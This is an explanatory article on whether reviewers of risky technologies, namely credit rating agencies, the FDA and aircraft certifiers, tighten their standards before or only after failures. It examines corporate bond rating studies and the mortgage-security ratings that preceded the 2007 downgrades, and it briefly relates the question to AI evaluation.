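# Do reviewers of risky technologies tighten their standards before failures or only after them?

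## What it means for a reviewer to tighten, and how to tell what prompted it

A reviewer is a body that judges whether a product, security, structure or AI model is safe enough to sell, use or build. Credit rating agencies do this for debt, drug regulators for medicines, and engineering certifiers for aircraft, bridges and nuclear reactors. Many of their standards are stricter than they were a century ago. The usual explanation is that tougher rules follow disasters, such as a medicine killing children or a new airliner crashing. Whether this explanation is right has become a practical question for AI evaluation, in which developers and outside bodies test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour to decide whether and how people may use them. If the first major AI failure could not be repaired, a reviewer that tightened its standards only after failures would act too late.

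### Three kinds of reviewer

Rating agencies such as Moody's, S&P and Fitch grade bonds and other debt by how likely the borrower is to repay. The borrower usually pays for the rating, an arrangement called issuer pays. A staff report from the US securities regulator, the SEC (2025), notes that this gives agencies a reason to grade generously to keep the client. Charging investors instead can also create pressure, because an influential subscriber may hold the bond and want a particular grade. An agency cannot forbid a sale, but a low grade raises the interest the borrower has to offer and requires some buyers, such as insurers, to hold more capital against the bond. The borrower can also seek a better grade from another agency, a practice known as rating shopping.

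The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine, based mainly on clinical trials that the companies pay for. Since 1992, companies have also paid a fee with each application, which was $573,500 in fiscal year 2004, according to Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007). When the FDA turns down an application, it usually sends a complete response letter telling the company that the application is not ready for approval (FDA, *Complete Response Letter Final Rule*). According to Pharmacy Times (2025), 37% of applications in the 2018 to 2022 fee cycle received such a letter. The company cannot sell the drug yet, but it can fix the faults and apply again.

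Engineering certifiers check designs, and in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this for aircraft. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*, it reviews the design, the manufacturer's plan for showing that the design meets the rules, ground and flight tests, and maintenance requirements. The FAA is publicly funded, but under delegated certification a unit of the manufacturer's own staff carries out part of the review. The manufacturer pays their salaries, but they answer to the FAA, according to the law firm Adams and Reese. The manufacturer cannot put the aircraft into ordinary commercial service without a certificate for the design.

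### Four ways to tighten a standard

A reviewer's standard consists of the tests, evidence and pass mark it requires before it approves a product or gives it a good grade. Tightening means changing the standard so that the same product would be less likely to pass or would get a lower grade. A rise in rejections alone doesn't show tightening, because the applications may have become worse.

A reviewer can tighten by raising the pass mark or by asking for more evidence, and the two have different effects. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) sets out three simplified versions of the FDA's standard. All use the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a trial result at least as good as the actual one if the drug did nothing, so a lower number means stronger evidence. Suppose a drug that works has an 80% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05 in any one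 trial. With independent trials and one-sided tests, the three rules perform as follows.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a useless drug passes | Chance that a working drug passes |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 in both of two trials | 0.25% | 64% |
| p below 0.01 in a single trial | 1% | about 56% |
| p below 0.05 in either of two trials | 9.75% | 96% |

More evidence can reduce both approvals of useless drugs and rejections of working ones, while a higher pass mark reduces the first but increases the second. The first rule has a laxer pass mark for each trial than the second rule, but it approves fewer useless drugs. It also rejects fewer working ones, because it draws on twice as much evidence. It requires a second trial, which costs $200 million according to the paper. Going from "either" to "both" raises the pass mark without adding evidence. Approvals of useless drugs fall by a factor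 of 39, but a third of the working drugs that used to pass now fail.

A reviewer can also apply a standard to more products, including ones it has already approved. After a 1962 law required proof that drugs were effective as well as safe, the FDA reviewed the medicines it had approved since 1938. It had nearly finished by 1984. By the FDA's own account, about a third of the medicines were ineffective.

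Finally, a reviewer can tighten by enforcing a rule it already has. SEC staff found that a medium-sized rating agency had failed for about five years to apply all its methods to one borrower, even though several of its rating committees had reviewed the borrower during that time. Correcting such a lapse can make review stricter without changing the published method.

### Four triggers, and the lag

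A trigger is whatever prompted a tightening. An invented case shows the four kinds of trigger. Suppose a national inspectorate approves cable cars, and its standard includes a room-temperature pull test on the clamp that holds each cabin to the rope. In January 2001 an engineer sends it a calculation indicating that the steel in one popular clamp turns brittle at about −25°C. The remedy is a second pull test in a cold chamber.

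When analysis alone is the trigger, the inspectorate's staff check the calculation, agree with it, and introduce the cold test in January 2002, though nothing has broken.

Suppose instead that the reviewers file the letter without acting on it. In January 2004, a clamp cracks overnight while its cabin hangs empty in the station, and a mechanic finds it in the morning. The reviewers introduce the cold test in January 2005. The crack is a near miss, an event that could have become a disaster but did not. A failed laboratory test would also count as one.

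If that had not happened either, the trigger might have been a failure elsewhere. In January 2007 a cabin with the same clamp falls in a neighbouring country, where other inspectors had passed it, and the cold test follows a year later. In the last version, nothing changes until January 2010, when a cabin falls at a resort that the inspectorate itself had approved, and the cold test takes effect in January 2011. The fall is a visible failure, meaning a loss that the public can see and trace to something a reviewer passed.

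The lag is the time from the first documented warning to the date the stricter standard takes effect. In the four versions it is one, four, seven and ten years. The count has to start at the warning because the stricter standard always takes effect exactly a year after the event that prompted it. If we counted from that event, the inspectorate could fairly claim to have acted as fast after the fatal accident as it ever does.

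Real cases can be harder to classify. The FDA's history of the 1962 law traces it in large part to hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver held, but adds that a disaster compelled its passage. Thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA never approved, had caused severe deformities in thousands of newborns outside the United States. "Failure elsewhere" is a better label for this than "near miss", because the injuries that moved Congress had already happened, though the FDA's history describes the episode from the American side, as a disaster narrowly averted. Analysis and disaster both contributed to the law, since much of it originated in the hearings and the disaster determined when it passed.

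### The two errors of review

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. Wrongful approval is passing something unsafe, and wrongful rejection is blocking or delaying something safe. Carpenter and Ting find both throughout government. A space agency, for example, can launch a doomed rocket or ground one that would have flown safely. These plain names are clearer than the statistical terms Type I and Type II error, which writers on drug policy use inconsistently. Carpenter and Ting call approving a bad drug a Type I error, while a columnist in The Daily Signal uses the same term for rejecting a good one.

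Wrongful approvals are usually easier to see than wrongful refusals or delays, because their victims can be identified. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a polemic against the agency's caution, gives the example of a sick child. If a new drug harms him, reporters can interview his parents and find out which officials approved it, but if he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents may never learn that the drug existed. In *The Invisible Graveyard*, Pandolfi quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, as saying that he could not find a single congressional committee investigation into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings to criticise approvals were too frequent to count.

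The asymmetry has limits, since AIDS patients knew what they were waiting for and made themselves heard. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, reviewed 15 studies of the agency, one of which linked media coverage and wealthy patient groups to faster reviews. In the other professions, too, the wronged party generally knows, though the public does not. A company whose bonds are rated too low notices the higher interest bill, and an aircraft maker notices a delayed certificate.

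Either error is hard to count. The best-known estimate of a wrongful rejection concerns beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs that reached the United States late. One critic blamed the delay for more than 10,000 deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call the claim plausible, but note that it wasn't based on a rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no replication. Researchers also can't just list the drugs that the FDA turned down and other countries accepted, because the FDA eventually approves most of those too, so they are left with measuring delay.

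The rate of wrongful approvals depends heavily on how they are measured. Of 196 drugs from 1976 to 1985 in Carpenter and Ting's data, half later needed serious label changes. Of 1,071 drugs that the FDA approved from 1984 on, only 6.1% later left the market in at least one other highly developed country. A withdrawal also does not prove that the reviewer made an error. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* reports an earlier argument by Carpenter and Ting that a withdrawal need not count as an error if nobody could have detected the harm during review and the regulator then took proper steps to detect it. For example, a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing in trials with 3,000 patients.

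### Traps in the evidence

The most successful early tightening is the hardest to find, because a prevented disaster leaves no record. If the cable-car inspectorate introduces its cold test in 2002 and no cabin ever falls, there is no accident report and no way to prove that one would have fallen. A list of famous cases will therefore make reviewers look more reactive than they are.

The date a law was signed can also mislead, because practice can shift years earlier in letters between officials and companies. The FDA's history of drug trials notes that the 1938 drug law did not specify which kinds of tests a company had to run, and that officials could hold up a drug by asking for more data. They could therefore raise the standard without Congress, and a later statute might only record what they already demanded. Practice can also lag behind written standards, as with the rating agency that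 left its own methods unused for five years.

The pool of products under review can also change. Companies decide what to submit by guessing what will pass, so a reviewer's rejection rate reflects their guesses as much as its standard. Suppose a regulator approves 60 of 100 applications and then tightens. Companies hold back their 20 weakest products, and the regulator approves 48 of the remaining 80. The approval rate is still 60%, although 12 fewer products got through. The number of products held back can be very large. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) cites an estimate of 30,000 abandoned candidates for every drug that enters the large final trials, and warns that too loose a policy could draw many of them in. Average credit ratings likewise fall when companies take on more debt, even if the agencies have changed nothing, so researchers have to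 ask what grade the same finances would have earned in different years.

Most research on the FDA measures how fast it reviews products, which is a poor proxy for how strict it is. Ten of the 15 studies that Forrest and colleagues found used review time as their main outcome. One of them attributed a 3.3-month cut in approval times to each additional 100 staff, but this effect of staffing is very little evidence about the standard for approval.

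Histories of regulation also tend to start from a disaster and work backwards. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes a common view among scholars that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. But this literature counts as crises Ralph Nader's report on car safety and Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, which eased the way for the US food and drug law of 1906. Both are works of investigation, closer to analysis than to an accident, and grouping them with the Bhopal gas leak makes the view fit more cases than it otherwise would. Historians seldom study quiet changes. Rating agencies publish revisions to their methods from time to time and commonly invite comments first, so the ratings record is one of the better places to look for such changes.

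### Four questions to ask of every case

1. What was known, and when? The answer should be a dated document, such as a memo, a failed test or a published paper, that was specific enough to act on. Almost every disaster turns out to have had its prophet, so it also matters how many similar warnings came to nothing.

2. What triggered the change? Where several events came close together, the trigger is the one without which the proposal would probably have stayed a proposal.

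3. How long was the lag? It runs until the stricter standard took effect, which may be well after a legislature voted for it or, if officials had already changed their practice, some time before.

4. Did the change last, and did it make review more accurate? A stricter standard is more accurate only if the wrongful approvals it prevents outweigh the wrongful rejections it adds, and a rule can answer a disaster without being able to stop the next one like it. An article from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who argue that the 1962 law would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. Laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the damage, and a drug application of the time covered too few births to show it reliably.

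## Corporate bond ratings, 1978 to 2012

Rating agencies have graded thousands of companies on the same scale for decades, and most of those companies publish their accounts. Researchers can therefore measure changes in rating standards more precisely than changes in the standards for drug review or aircraft certification. S&P's scale has 21 grades, from AAA for the safest borrowers through AA+, AA and AA- down to C. Each step is called a notch. Companies rated BBB- or above are investment grade, and those rated lower are speculative grade, or junk.

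American companies' credit ratings fell from the 1980s onwards. Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo (2011), in *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?*, studied a sample that leaves out banks and utilities. It had 26 AAA companies out of 629 in 1985, and 5 out of 1,180 in 2009. Either the companies had become riskier or the agencies had become stricter.

### Separating weaker companies from stricter agencies

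*The Declining Credit Quality of U.S. Corporate Debt* (Blume, Lim and Mackinlay, 1998) introduced the method that most later studies adapt. The method is to predict each company's grade from its finances, then check whether companies with the same finances received lower grades in later years.

The researchers first collect each company's grade in every year, along with seven figures about the company. Five are its profit margin, long-term debt and total debt as shares of assets, stock-market value adjusted for inflation, and interest coverage, which is profit divided by the interest bill. The other two measure swings in the share price. Beta measures how much the price moves with the whole market, and idiosyncratic risk measures how much it moves for reasons particular to the company.

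Amato and Furfine (2003) explain in *Are credit ratings procyclical?* that raising interest coverage from 2 to 4 makes a company much safer, while raising it from 40 to 42 hardly matters. The model therefore splits coverage into bands at 5, 10 and 20 and gives each band its own weight. A company with coverage of 12 gets 5 in the first band, 5 in the second and 2 in the third.

Next, the researchers fit one equation to all the companies and years together:

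Zᵢₜ = αₜ + β₁X₁ᵢₜ + β₂X₂ᵢₜ + … + εᵢₜ

This model is an ordered probit. Z is a creditworthiness score for company *i* in year *t*, the Xs are the company's financial figures, and the βs are the weights on them. The ε covers whatever is peculiar to that company in that year. A set of cut-offs turns the score into a grade. The weights and cut-offs are the same in every year. The cut-offs need not be evenly spaced, so the step from AAA to AA+ can differ in size from the step from BB to BB-.

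Each year has its own intercept, α. If α falls from one year to the next, a company with unchanged finances gets a lower score and may get a lower grade, so a falling α indicates a stricter standard.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. To keep it simple, let one point of score equal one notch, with C at 1 and AAA at 21, and use only two financial figures:

score = intercept + 0.5 × interest coverage − 10 × (debt ÷ assets)

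In 1985 the intercept is 15. A company with coverage of 6 and debt equal to 40% of its assets scores 15 + 3 − 4 = 14, which is BBB+. By 1995 its coverage has dropped to 4, its debt has reached 50% of assets, and the intercept has fallen to 14. It now scores 14 + 2 − 5 = 11, which is BB+, three notches lower. At the 1985 intercept its new finances would have scored 12, or BBB-, so two of the lost notches come from its weaker finances and the third comes from the stricter standard, which moves it from investment grade to speculative grade.

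The method's weakness is that nobody observes the intercept directly. It includes anything that moved all companies' grades in a given year and that the financial figures don't reflect. A change in the agencies' standards is one possible cause, and later critics have suggested others.

Blume and his co-authors applied the method to the years 1978 to 1995. They found that standards had become stricter and that this explained at least part of the decline in ratings.

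### Three notches in 24 years

Baghai and colleagues extended the measurement to 2009, using S&P's grades and a longer list of financial figures. The table gives their estimates of how many notches S&P's grade for the same company would have fallen since 1985. The first column comes from a model that includes beta and idiosyncratic risk, and the second from a model that uses only company accounts.

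| Year | With share-price risk | Accounts only |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 1990 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 1995 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| 2000 | 1.98 | 1.94 |
| 2002 | 2.19 | 2.30 |
| 2007 | 3.16 | 3.41 |
| 2009 | 3.12 | 3.35 |

A company rated AAA in 1985 would have been rated only AA- in 2009, and a BBB company would have lost its investment grade. The chance that a company with average finances would be rated speculative grade rose from 18% to 81%. The trend persisted when the researchers followed only companies already in the sample in 1985, when they compared each company with its own earlier record, and when they accounted for companies that make their reported earnings look better.

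Baghai and colleagues (2014) concluded that the tightening was not fully warranted. If stricter grades had only reflected a riskier economy, companies with a given grade should have kept defaulting at about the same rate. Using Moody's grades, the researchers found that defaults had declined significantly within both investment and speculative grades. In their 2011 working paper, which used S&P's default figures, they could not tell whether the rate had changed, because booms and recessions obscured any trend.

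Bond prices support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Some companies in later years received worse grades than the standard of 1985 to 1996 predicted. Investors charged these companies less interest than others with the same actual grade. If the old standard had merely been too lenient, its predictions should have been worthless to investors who already knew the new grade. But investors reversed only between an eighth and a third of the effect of the harsher grade. The rest amounted to a mild form of wrongful rejection. It cost the companies money, and they responded by cutting their net new debt by about 8% of the average amount for each notch of extra severity.

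### Before or after Enron

Much of this tightening came before the energy trader Enron collapsed. By 2000, the standard had tightened by 1.98 of the eventual 3.12 notches in the first column of the table. The pace was about the same before and after the collapse, at 0.95 notches from 1995 to 2000 and 0.96 from 2002 to 2007. Baghai and colleagues note that pressure after Enron can't fully explain a trend that goes back to at least 1986.

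Alp (2013), in *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards*, reached a different conclusion by examining investment and speculative grades separately. From 1985 to 2002, investment-grade standards tightened by 1.1 notches while speculative-grade standards loosened by 0.6. Both became stricter around 2002, and by 2007 investment-grade standards had tightened by another 1.3 notches and speculative-grade standards by 1. For all companies together, standards tightened by 1.5 notches over that later period.

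The timing fits the scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. In March 2002 Congress held a hearing on Enron and the rating agencies, titled "Rating the Raters", and the agencies faced a threat that lawmakers would open their industry to more competition. Alp infers that agencies take significant steps to correct their ratings only after high-profile failures, or "visible failures" in the terms used for the cable-car inspectorate.

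Pooling the two groups hides the loosening, but it can't explain the whole disagreement, because an average of 1.1 notches tighter and 0.6 looser can't reach 2 notches tighter. Part of the gap probably comes from companies that move between the groups. When a stricter agency lowers a company from BBB- to BB+, the company changes groups, and neither group's figure includes the full downgrade. Alp's own results after 2002 suggest this, since the figure for all companies together, 1.5 notches, is larger than the figure for either group.

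The mix of companies also matters. Baghai and colleagues could reproduce Alp's pattern for speculative grade, but it vanished when they compared each company only with its own past. On that comparison, speculative-grade standards had been tightening since 1986. Most of the growth in rated companies between 1985 and 2002 came from first-time speculative-grade borrowers, and Alp argues that agencies graded them generously to win their business. Standards could therefore have risen for established companies while agencies were lenient with newcomers. But over their whole period, Baghai and colleagues found that newly rated companies got grades 0.3 notches worse than others with similar finances, which fits poorly with this explanation. That figure is an average over all grades and years, so it doesn't rule out generosity towards speculative-grade newcomers in the 1990s.

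Alp's division is more useful for judging whether reviewers act before failures, because investment-grade companies rarely default and most ratings that prove too generous are below investment grade. In that lower range, the agencies appear to have loosened their standards while the market was growing and tightened them after an embarrassing scandal. Alp also found that looser ratings were associated with higher default rates.

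Recessions make it harder to tell what triggered a tightening, because scandals and bankruptcies tend to surface when the economy turns down. Amato and Furfine found that new and newly changed ratings were lower in downturns and higher in booms than the companies' finances justified. The United States was in recession in 2001, so some tightening might have followed even without Enron. But the stricter standards lasted until 2007, through several years of growth, when this pattern should have raised ratings.

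Ballis, Ioannidis and Sifodaskalakis (2024), in *Structural Shifts in Bank Credit Ratings*, studied commercial banks worldwide from 1990 to 2015. They report that all three big agencies also tightened their bank ratings during the 2008 crisis and kept lowering them afterwards.

Even if the measurements are right, a slow drift toward stricter ratings with no known cause is weak evidence that agencies saw trouble coming. None of these studies identifies a decision by an agency to become stricter in the late 1980s or 1990s, or a dated warning that might have prompted one. Without a dated warning, the lag between warning and tightening can't be measured. Baghai and colleagues leave the cause of the drift open.

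### Whether the tightening happened at all

*The myth of tightening credit rating standards in the market for corporate debt* (2024) challenges this line of research. It attributes most of the movement in the yearly intercepts to two stock-market measures in the model, market value and idiosyncratic risk. When the researchers instead measured each company's risk relative to the average company in the economy, their model explained ratings better and showed little sign of tightening.

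Market value can create a false trend. Suppose the model adds one notch for every doubling of a company's market value after inflation, and a long boom doubles the value of every company. The model then predicts that every grade will rise by a notch. If agencies grade companies relative to one another, they have no reason to raise any grade. Actual grades don't change, so the intercept has to fall by a notch to fit them. According to Amato and Furfine, agencies do insist that their ratings rank companies by risk at a given time and are not fixed probabilities of default.

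The challenge doesn't rule out all of the three-notch tightening. The accounts-only column in the table uses no stock-market data and still reaches 3.35 notches by 2009. But that model includes company size, measured by inflation-adjusted assets, which also grew. The logarithm of assets for the average company rose by 0.85 between 1985 and 2009, and each unit raises the model's predicted rating by about 1.25 notches, so growth accounts for roughly 1.1 of the 3.35 notches. If agencies judge size only relative to other companies, about a third of the measured tightening disappears.

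The same rough calculation removes about half of the 1.1 notches of tightening that the accounts-only model shows for 2002 to 2007, the years in which Alp finds the response to Enron. A model that includes market value is even more vulnerable to this problem. Share prices slumped from 2000 to 2002 and then recovered until 2007, and a recovery in prices looks like tightening for the reason just given. The challenge therefore weakens both interpretations, because it puts both the earlier trend and the size of the shift after 2002 in doubt.

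The finding that defaults declined within grades still holds, because it doesn't depend on the yearly intercepts. But defaults would also decline within grades if companies in general became safer while the agencies kept ranking them against each other. A company with unchanged finances would then get a lower grade than before. This counts as tightening, but nobody at the agency would have decided to do it, and they might not have noticed it.

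### Whether late tightening made ratings more accurate

The response to Enron seems to have improved ratings. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) cites work by Cheng and Neamtiu comparing ratings before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate accounting. After the law, agencies downgraded companies sooner, rated them more accurately, and changed their ratings less erratically.

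After mortgage securities that agencies had rated highly defaulted in large numbers, Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. The law made it easier for investors to sue an agency over a bad rating and for the SEC to punish one. It also covered corporate bond ratings, although the visible failure had been in mortgage securities.

Dimitrov and colleagues compared 18,606 corporate bond rating announcements from before the law with 8,019 from after it, up to May 2012. They found that, for companies with similar finances, the odds of a speculative grade were 1.19 times as high after the law. A company with a 50% chance of a speculative grade before the law would have had about a 54% chance after it.

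Stricter ratings could also have been more accurate, so the study also counted false warnings, meaning speculative-grade ratings on bonds that did not default within a year. With the companies' finances held constant, the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times higher after the law. The raw share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2% because companies were recovering from the recession, but their recovery should have produced a larger drop.

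The term "false warning" is too harsh, because a BB grade indicates a higher risk of default without predicting one, and the great majority of BB companies survive any given year. The result held when the researchers counted only grades of B+ or lower and allowed two years for a default. A more serious limitation is that no investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year. The agencies had no wrongful approvals of that kind to eliminate, so the comparison could show the drawbacks of a stricter standard but hardly any benefit. A benefit might appear only in a worse recession.

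Investors' reactions are harder to explain away. A downgrade lowered the bond's price by an average of 1.02% before the law and 0.65% after it. The average drop in the company's share price shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%. Dimitrov and colleagues take this to mean that investors had begun to give less weight to downgrades, knowing that an agency might be protecting itself. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

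The economic recovery might have produced some of these results, but it does not easily explain why they were strongest in industries where Fitch, the third-largest agency, had few clients. The odds of a false warning rose by a factor of 8.2 in those industries, compared with 1.35 elsewhere. Moody's and S&P had the most business to lose there from a damaged reputation. In the same tests around the 2001 recession, ratings also became harsher and false warnings more common, but share prices continued to react to downgrades as strongly as before.

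After the same crisis, the European Union gave a new regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority, direct supervision of rating agencies in July 2011, and in May 2013 it gave investors and borrowers a right to sue the agencies. In *Regulating rating agencies*, Jones, Alsakka and colleagues (2022) followed the ratings of 758 banks and other financial institutions in 27 countries from 2006 to 2016. After July 2011 the odds of a speculative grade were 1.36 times higher. They counted a speculative grade as a false warning if the institution did not default, need government support or go through a forced merger within a year. The odds of a false warning were 1.47 times higher after July 2011 and about twice as high after the right to sue came in.

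Before July 2011, an institution's share price fell by about 0.6% when an agency downgraded it or warned of a possible downgrade. After that date, share prices showed no significant fall. The euro debt crisis overlapped with these years, but the researchers controlled for conditions in each country in each year.

Unlike in the United States, the effect was no stronger where the agencies had more reputation to protect. Jones and colleagues conclude that the agencies were avoiding penalties, which would apply in any country, and the new European regulator later fined both Fitch and Moody's. European upgrades, which investors had previously ignored, began to raise share prices by about 0.4%. Investors had more reason to believe an upgrade because an agency now took a legal risk when it gave a higher grade.

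## Mortgage securities ratings before the 2007 downgrades

Moody's and S&P may have been grading companies more strictly in these years, but they also gave top grades to a fast-growing kind of debt backed by home loans. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of these mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Many contained subprime loans, which lenders make to borrowers with poor credit records. By early 2010 the agencies had cut to junk 93% of the AAA subprime securities issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007, according to *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010). The Senate subcommittee that held the hearing had investigated the agencies and obtained internal emails, which help to date the warnings that came before the downgrades.

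### How a pool of risky loans produces AAA debt

An arranger, usually an investment bank or mortgage company, pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments. The claims are divided into slices, or tranches, ranked by priority. Payments go to the most senior slice first, so defaults hurt the lowest slice first. A slice's protection against losses is called credit enhancement. With enough of it, even a pool of poor loans can support some AAA debt, and the rating agency has to judge how much is enough.

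The risk to each slice of a mortgage pool depends on default correlation, which is how likely the loans are to default together. In an invented pool of three $100,000 loans, each loan has a 10% chance of default, and a defaulted loan pays nothing. The junior slice absorbs the first default, the middle slice the second and the senior slice the third. If the loans default independently, the chance that the senior slice loses its money is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

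Now suppose that all three loans depend on house prices. There is a 10% chance that prices fall, in which case each loan has a 55% chance of default. Otherwise each has a 5% chance. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 10%, but the probability that the senior slice loses its money is now 0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³, or about 1.7%.

| Slice | Chance of loss, independent loans | Chance of loss, loans that depend on house prices |
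|---|---|---|
| Junior | 27.1% | 21.9% |
| Middle | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Senior | 0.1% | 1.7% |

Correlation shifts some of the expected loss from the junior slice to the slices above, but doesn't change the total for the pool, so each column adds up to 30%.

Arrangers then gathered slices of many mortgage pools, often ones rated BBB, into a new pool called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and cut that into slices too. Suppose a CDO holds the middle slices of three pools like the one above, and its senior slice loses money only if all three fail. If the loans default independently, the chance of that is 0.028³, or about 1 in 46,000. If one fall in house prices hits all three pools, the chance is about 1 in 53. AAA investments have historically had expected losses below 0.05% and BBB investments below 1%, according to Levin. An agency that assumed independence would therefore rate this slice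 AAA, even though the correlation makes it riskier than BBB.

The agencies' models allowed for some correlation, but how much was a matter of judgement. Arturo Cifuentes had rated CDOs at Moody's until 1999. In the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearing record, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), he recalled that around the end of 2006 the agencies were changing their correlation assumptions in a way that amounted to relaxing the standard.

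### Outdated loan data and an unfunded model

S&P's mortgage model estimated each loan's chance of default from the records of earlier loans, but lending had since changed. In the late 1990s, for example, lenders offered stated-income loans, made without verifying the borrower's income, to doctors, lawyers and self-employed people with excellent credit. By 2004 and 2005, lenders were offering these loans to much weaker borrowers, and there were signs that brokers were influencing the stated incomes. The good record of the earlier loans was therefore a poor guide to how likely the later borrowers were to default.

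Frank Raiter ran S&P's mortgage ratings from 1995 to 2005. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (Raiter, 2010) describes a 1996 version of S&P's model built on about 250,000 loans and a version from late 2002 or early 2003 built on about 650,000. By then his analysts were collecting records of 2.8 million loans for the next version. Their preliminary analysis, finished by early 2004, suggested that the model in use understated the risk of some subprime and some Alt-A loans, the latter typically having little documentation.

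Raiter asked for money to develop the new version in the 2003, 2004 and 2005 budgets, and management refused each time. His group already rated more than 90% of the market. *PART 11* (2011), a web copy of part of the subcommittee's final report, quotes him as saying that a better model would not have added to S&P's revenues. But he wrote in his statement that management gave no reasons, and he said at the hearing that he did not know why it had refused, so the revenue explanation is probably his own inference.

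Raiter had an interest in blaming his superiors, but an email from the time supports his main points. On 23 March 2005, S&P researcher Frank Parisi wrote that the team had seen the subprime and Alt-A numbers going up when it reviewed the new version's results a year earlier, and that S&P could have released the new version months before if it did not have to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". That month S&P adjusted the old model instead. Raiter understood that it used multipliers, which his group called "magic numbers" and used as a stopgap when it lacked the data for a full analysis. As far as he knew, S&P never used the version based on 2.8 million loans.

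Raiter believes that if S&P had adopted this version in late 2004 or early 2005, securities containing the worst loans would have become unprofitable. This may be too optimistic, because arrangers could have gone to an agency with a laxer standard. Managers from S&P and Moody's acknowledged at the hearing that rating shopping took place.

### A stricter standard for new securities only

S&P tightened its standard before any large public failure. In mid-2005 it required more credit enhancement, or protection against losses, for option ARMs, which are adjustable-rate loans that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grows. In July 2006 it made a major change to its mortgage model that required 40% more protection for a BBB slice of a subprime pool. A slice that had needed protection against losses of 5% of the pool would now need protection against 7%. The change followed reports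 of careless lending and a rise in late payments, so the trigger was closest to a failed test. The change also carried a commercial risk. A May 2006 email in S&P's files warned that S&P's ratings could end up five notches below the Moody's equivalent and ruin its mortgage business.

The new standard was still far too lenient. Nearly all the securities issued in 2007 came after the change, yet the share of that year's AAA subprime securities that later fell to junk was only two percentage points lower than for 2006. Loan quality may have worsened, cancelling out part of the benefit.

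S&P also chose not to apply the July 2006 model to securities it had already rated. Susan Barnes, who ran its mortgage ratings at the time, agreed at the hearing that the new model could have given many of them different ratings when they were issued. According to Levin, Moody's likewise strengthened its model without applying it to existing securities. S&P had revised its CDO model in the summer of 2005 but held it back for more than a year while staff debated how to justify not retesting old CDOs.

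Peter D'Erchia, who oversaw the monitoring of existing ratings at S&P, defended this policy. He argued that a model has to predict how borrowers will behave, whereas his group received monthly figures on who had actually fallen behind. That is a reasonable argument for using the payment figures as well as the model, but S&P usually wanted at least 12 months of them. Until February 2007, it also waited for losses to develop before warning that it might downgrade a security, which meant it could only react to failure.

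Raiter testified that senior managers also feared re-rating old securities would make ratings less stable and cost the company revenue. In October 2005, one of D'Erchia's staff gave a shortage of people as a main reason for not reviewing old securities under new assumptions, though D'Erchia denied this at the hearing. As a result, two securities with the same grade could have passed very different tests, and investors had no simple way to tell them apart.

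### From late payments to mass downgrades

Borrowers fell behind unusually fast on subprime loans made in 2006, and nearly 10% of the loans were delinquent by the end of that year. S&P staff had been discussing the problem for months. In September 2006 one employee reported that the head of mortgage monitoring was seeing losses on individual loans as high as the low 50s per cent. The employee wanted to publish the data but thought it might be "too much of a powder keg".

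D'Erchia testified that by late 2006 he thought S&P should downgrade subprime securities significantly. The head of his division first wanted more work on whether late payments would turn into losses. In February 2007 the head of monitoring, Ernestine Warner, wrote that a colleague in charge of rating criteria did not expect the ratings to last through the year. She also wrote that she did not have enough staff for her group's existing work.

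S&P and Moody's continued to give AAA ratings to new mortgage securities into 2007. In January, an S&P analyst asked whether to take special care with loans from Fremont, a lender whose loans had been performing badly. A senior colleague replied that S&P did not treat them any differently. That spring, both agencies gave AAA ratings to five slices of a security backed by Fremont loans. All five were later downgraded to junk.

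Between 10 and 12 July 2007, Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime securities. In the same month, both gave AAA ratings to slices of a CDO called Delphinus, which they downgraded within six months. Moody's was still preparing to rate new CDOs in September, when Eric Kolchinsky, who managed that business, learned that the company was about to cut its ratings of 2006 subprime bonds severely. The new CDOs contained such bonds, and analysts were supposed to rely on the bonds' existing ratings. After Kolchinsky complained to a senior manager, Moody's announced on 21 September that it would mark down the bonds when rating new CDOs. Moody's downgraded more than $33 billion of subprime securities in October, and S&P downgraded over 8,000 mortgage securities and CDOs on 30 January 2008.

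S&P made a partial adjustment about one year after the analysis of early 2004. The stricter model for new securities came about two and a half years after the analysis, and the agencies downgraded old securities on a large scale after about three and a half years.

The long delay also made the correction more damaging. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the subcommittee had concluded that the sudden mass downgrades, perhaps more than any other single event, were the immediate trigger for the financial crisis. Some investors, such as pension funds, could not hold debt rated below investment grade, and the market for subprime securities collapsed almost immediately. If the agencies had downgraded the weakest securities in 2005, as Raiter thought they should have, investors would have had an earlier warning and fewer of these securities to sell.

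### Testing the agencies' defence

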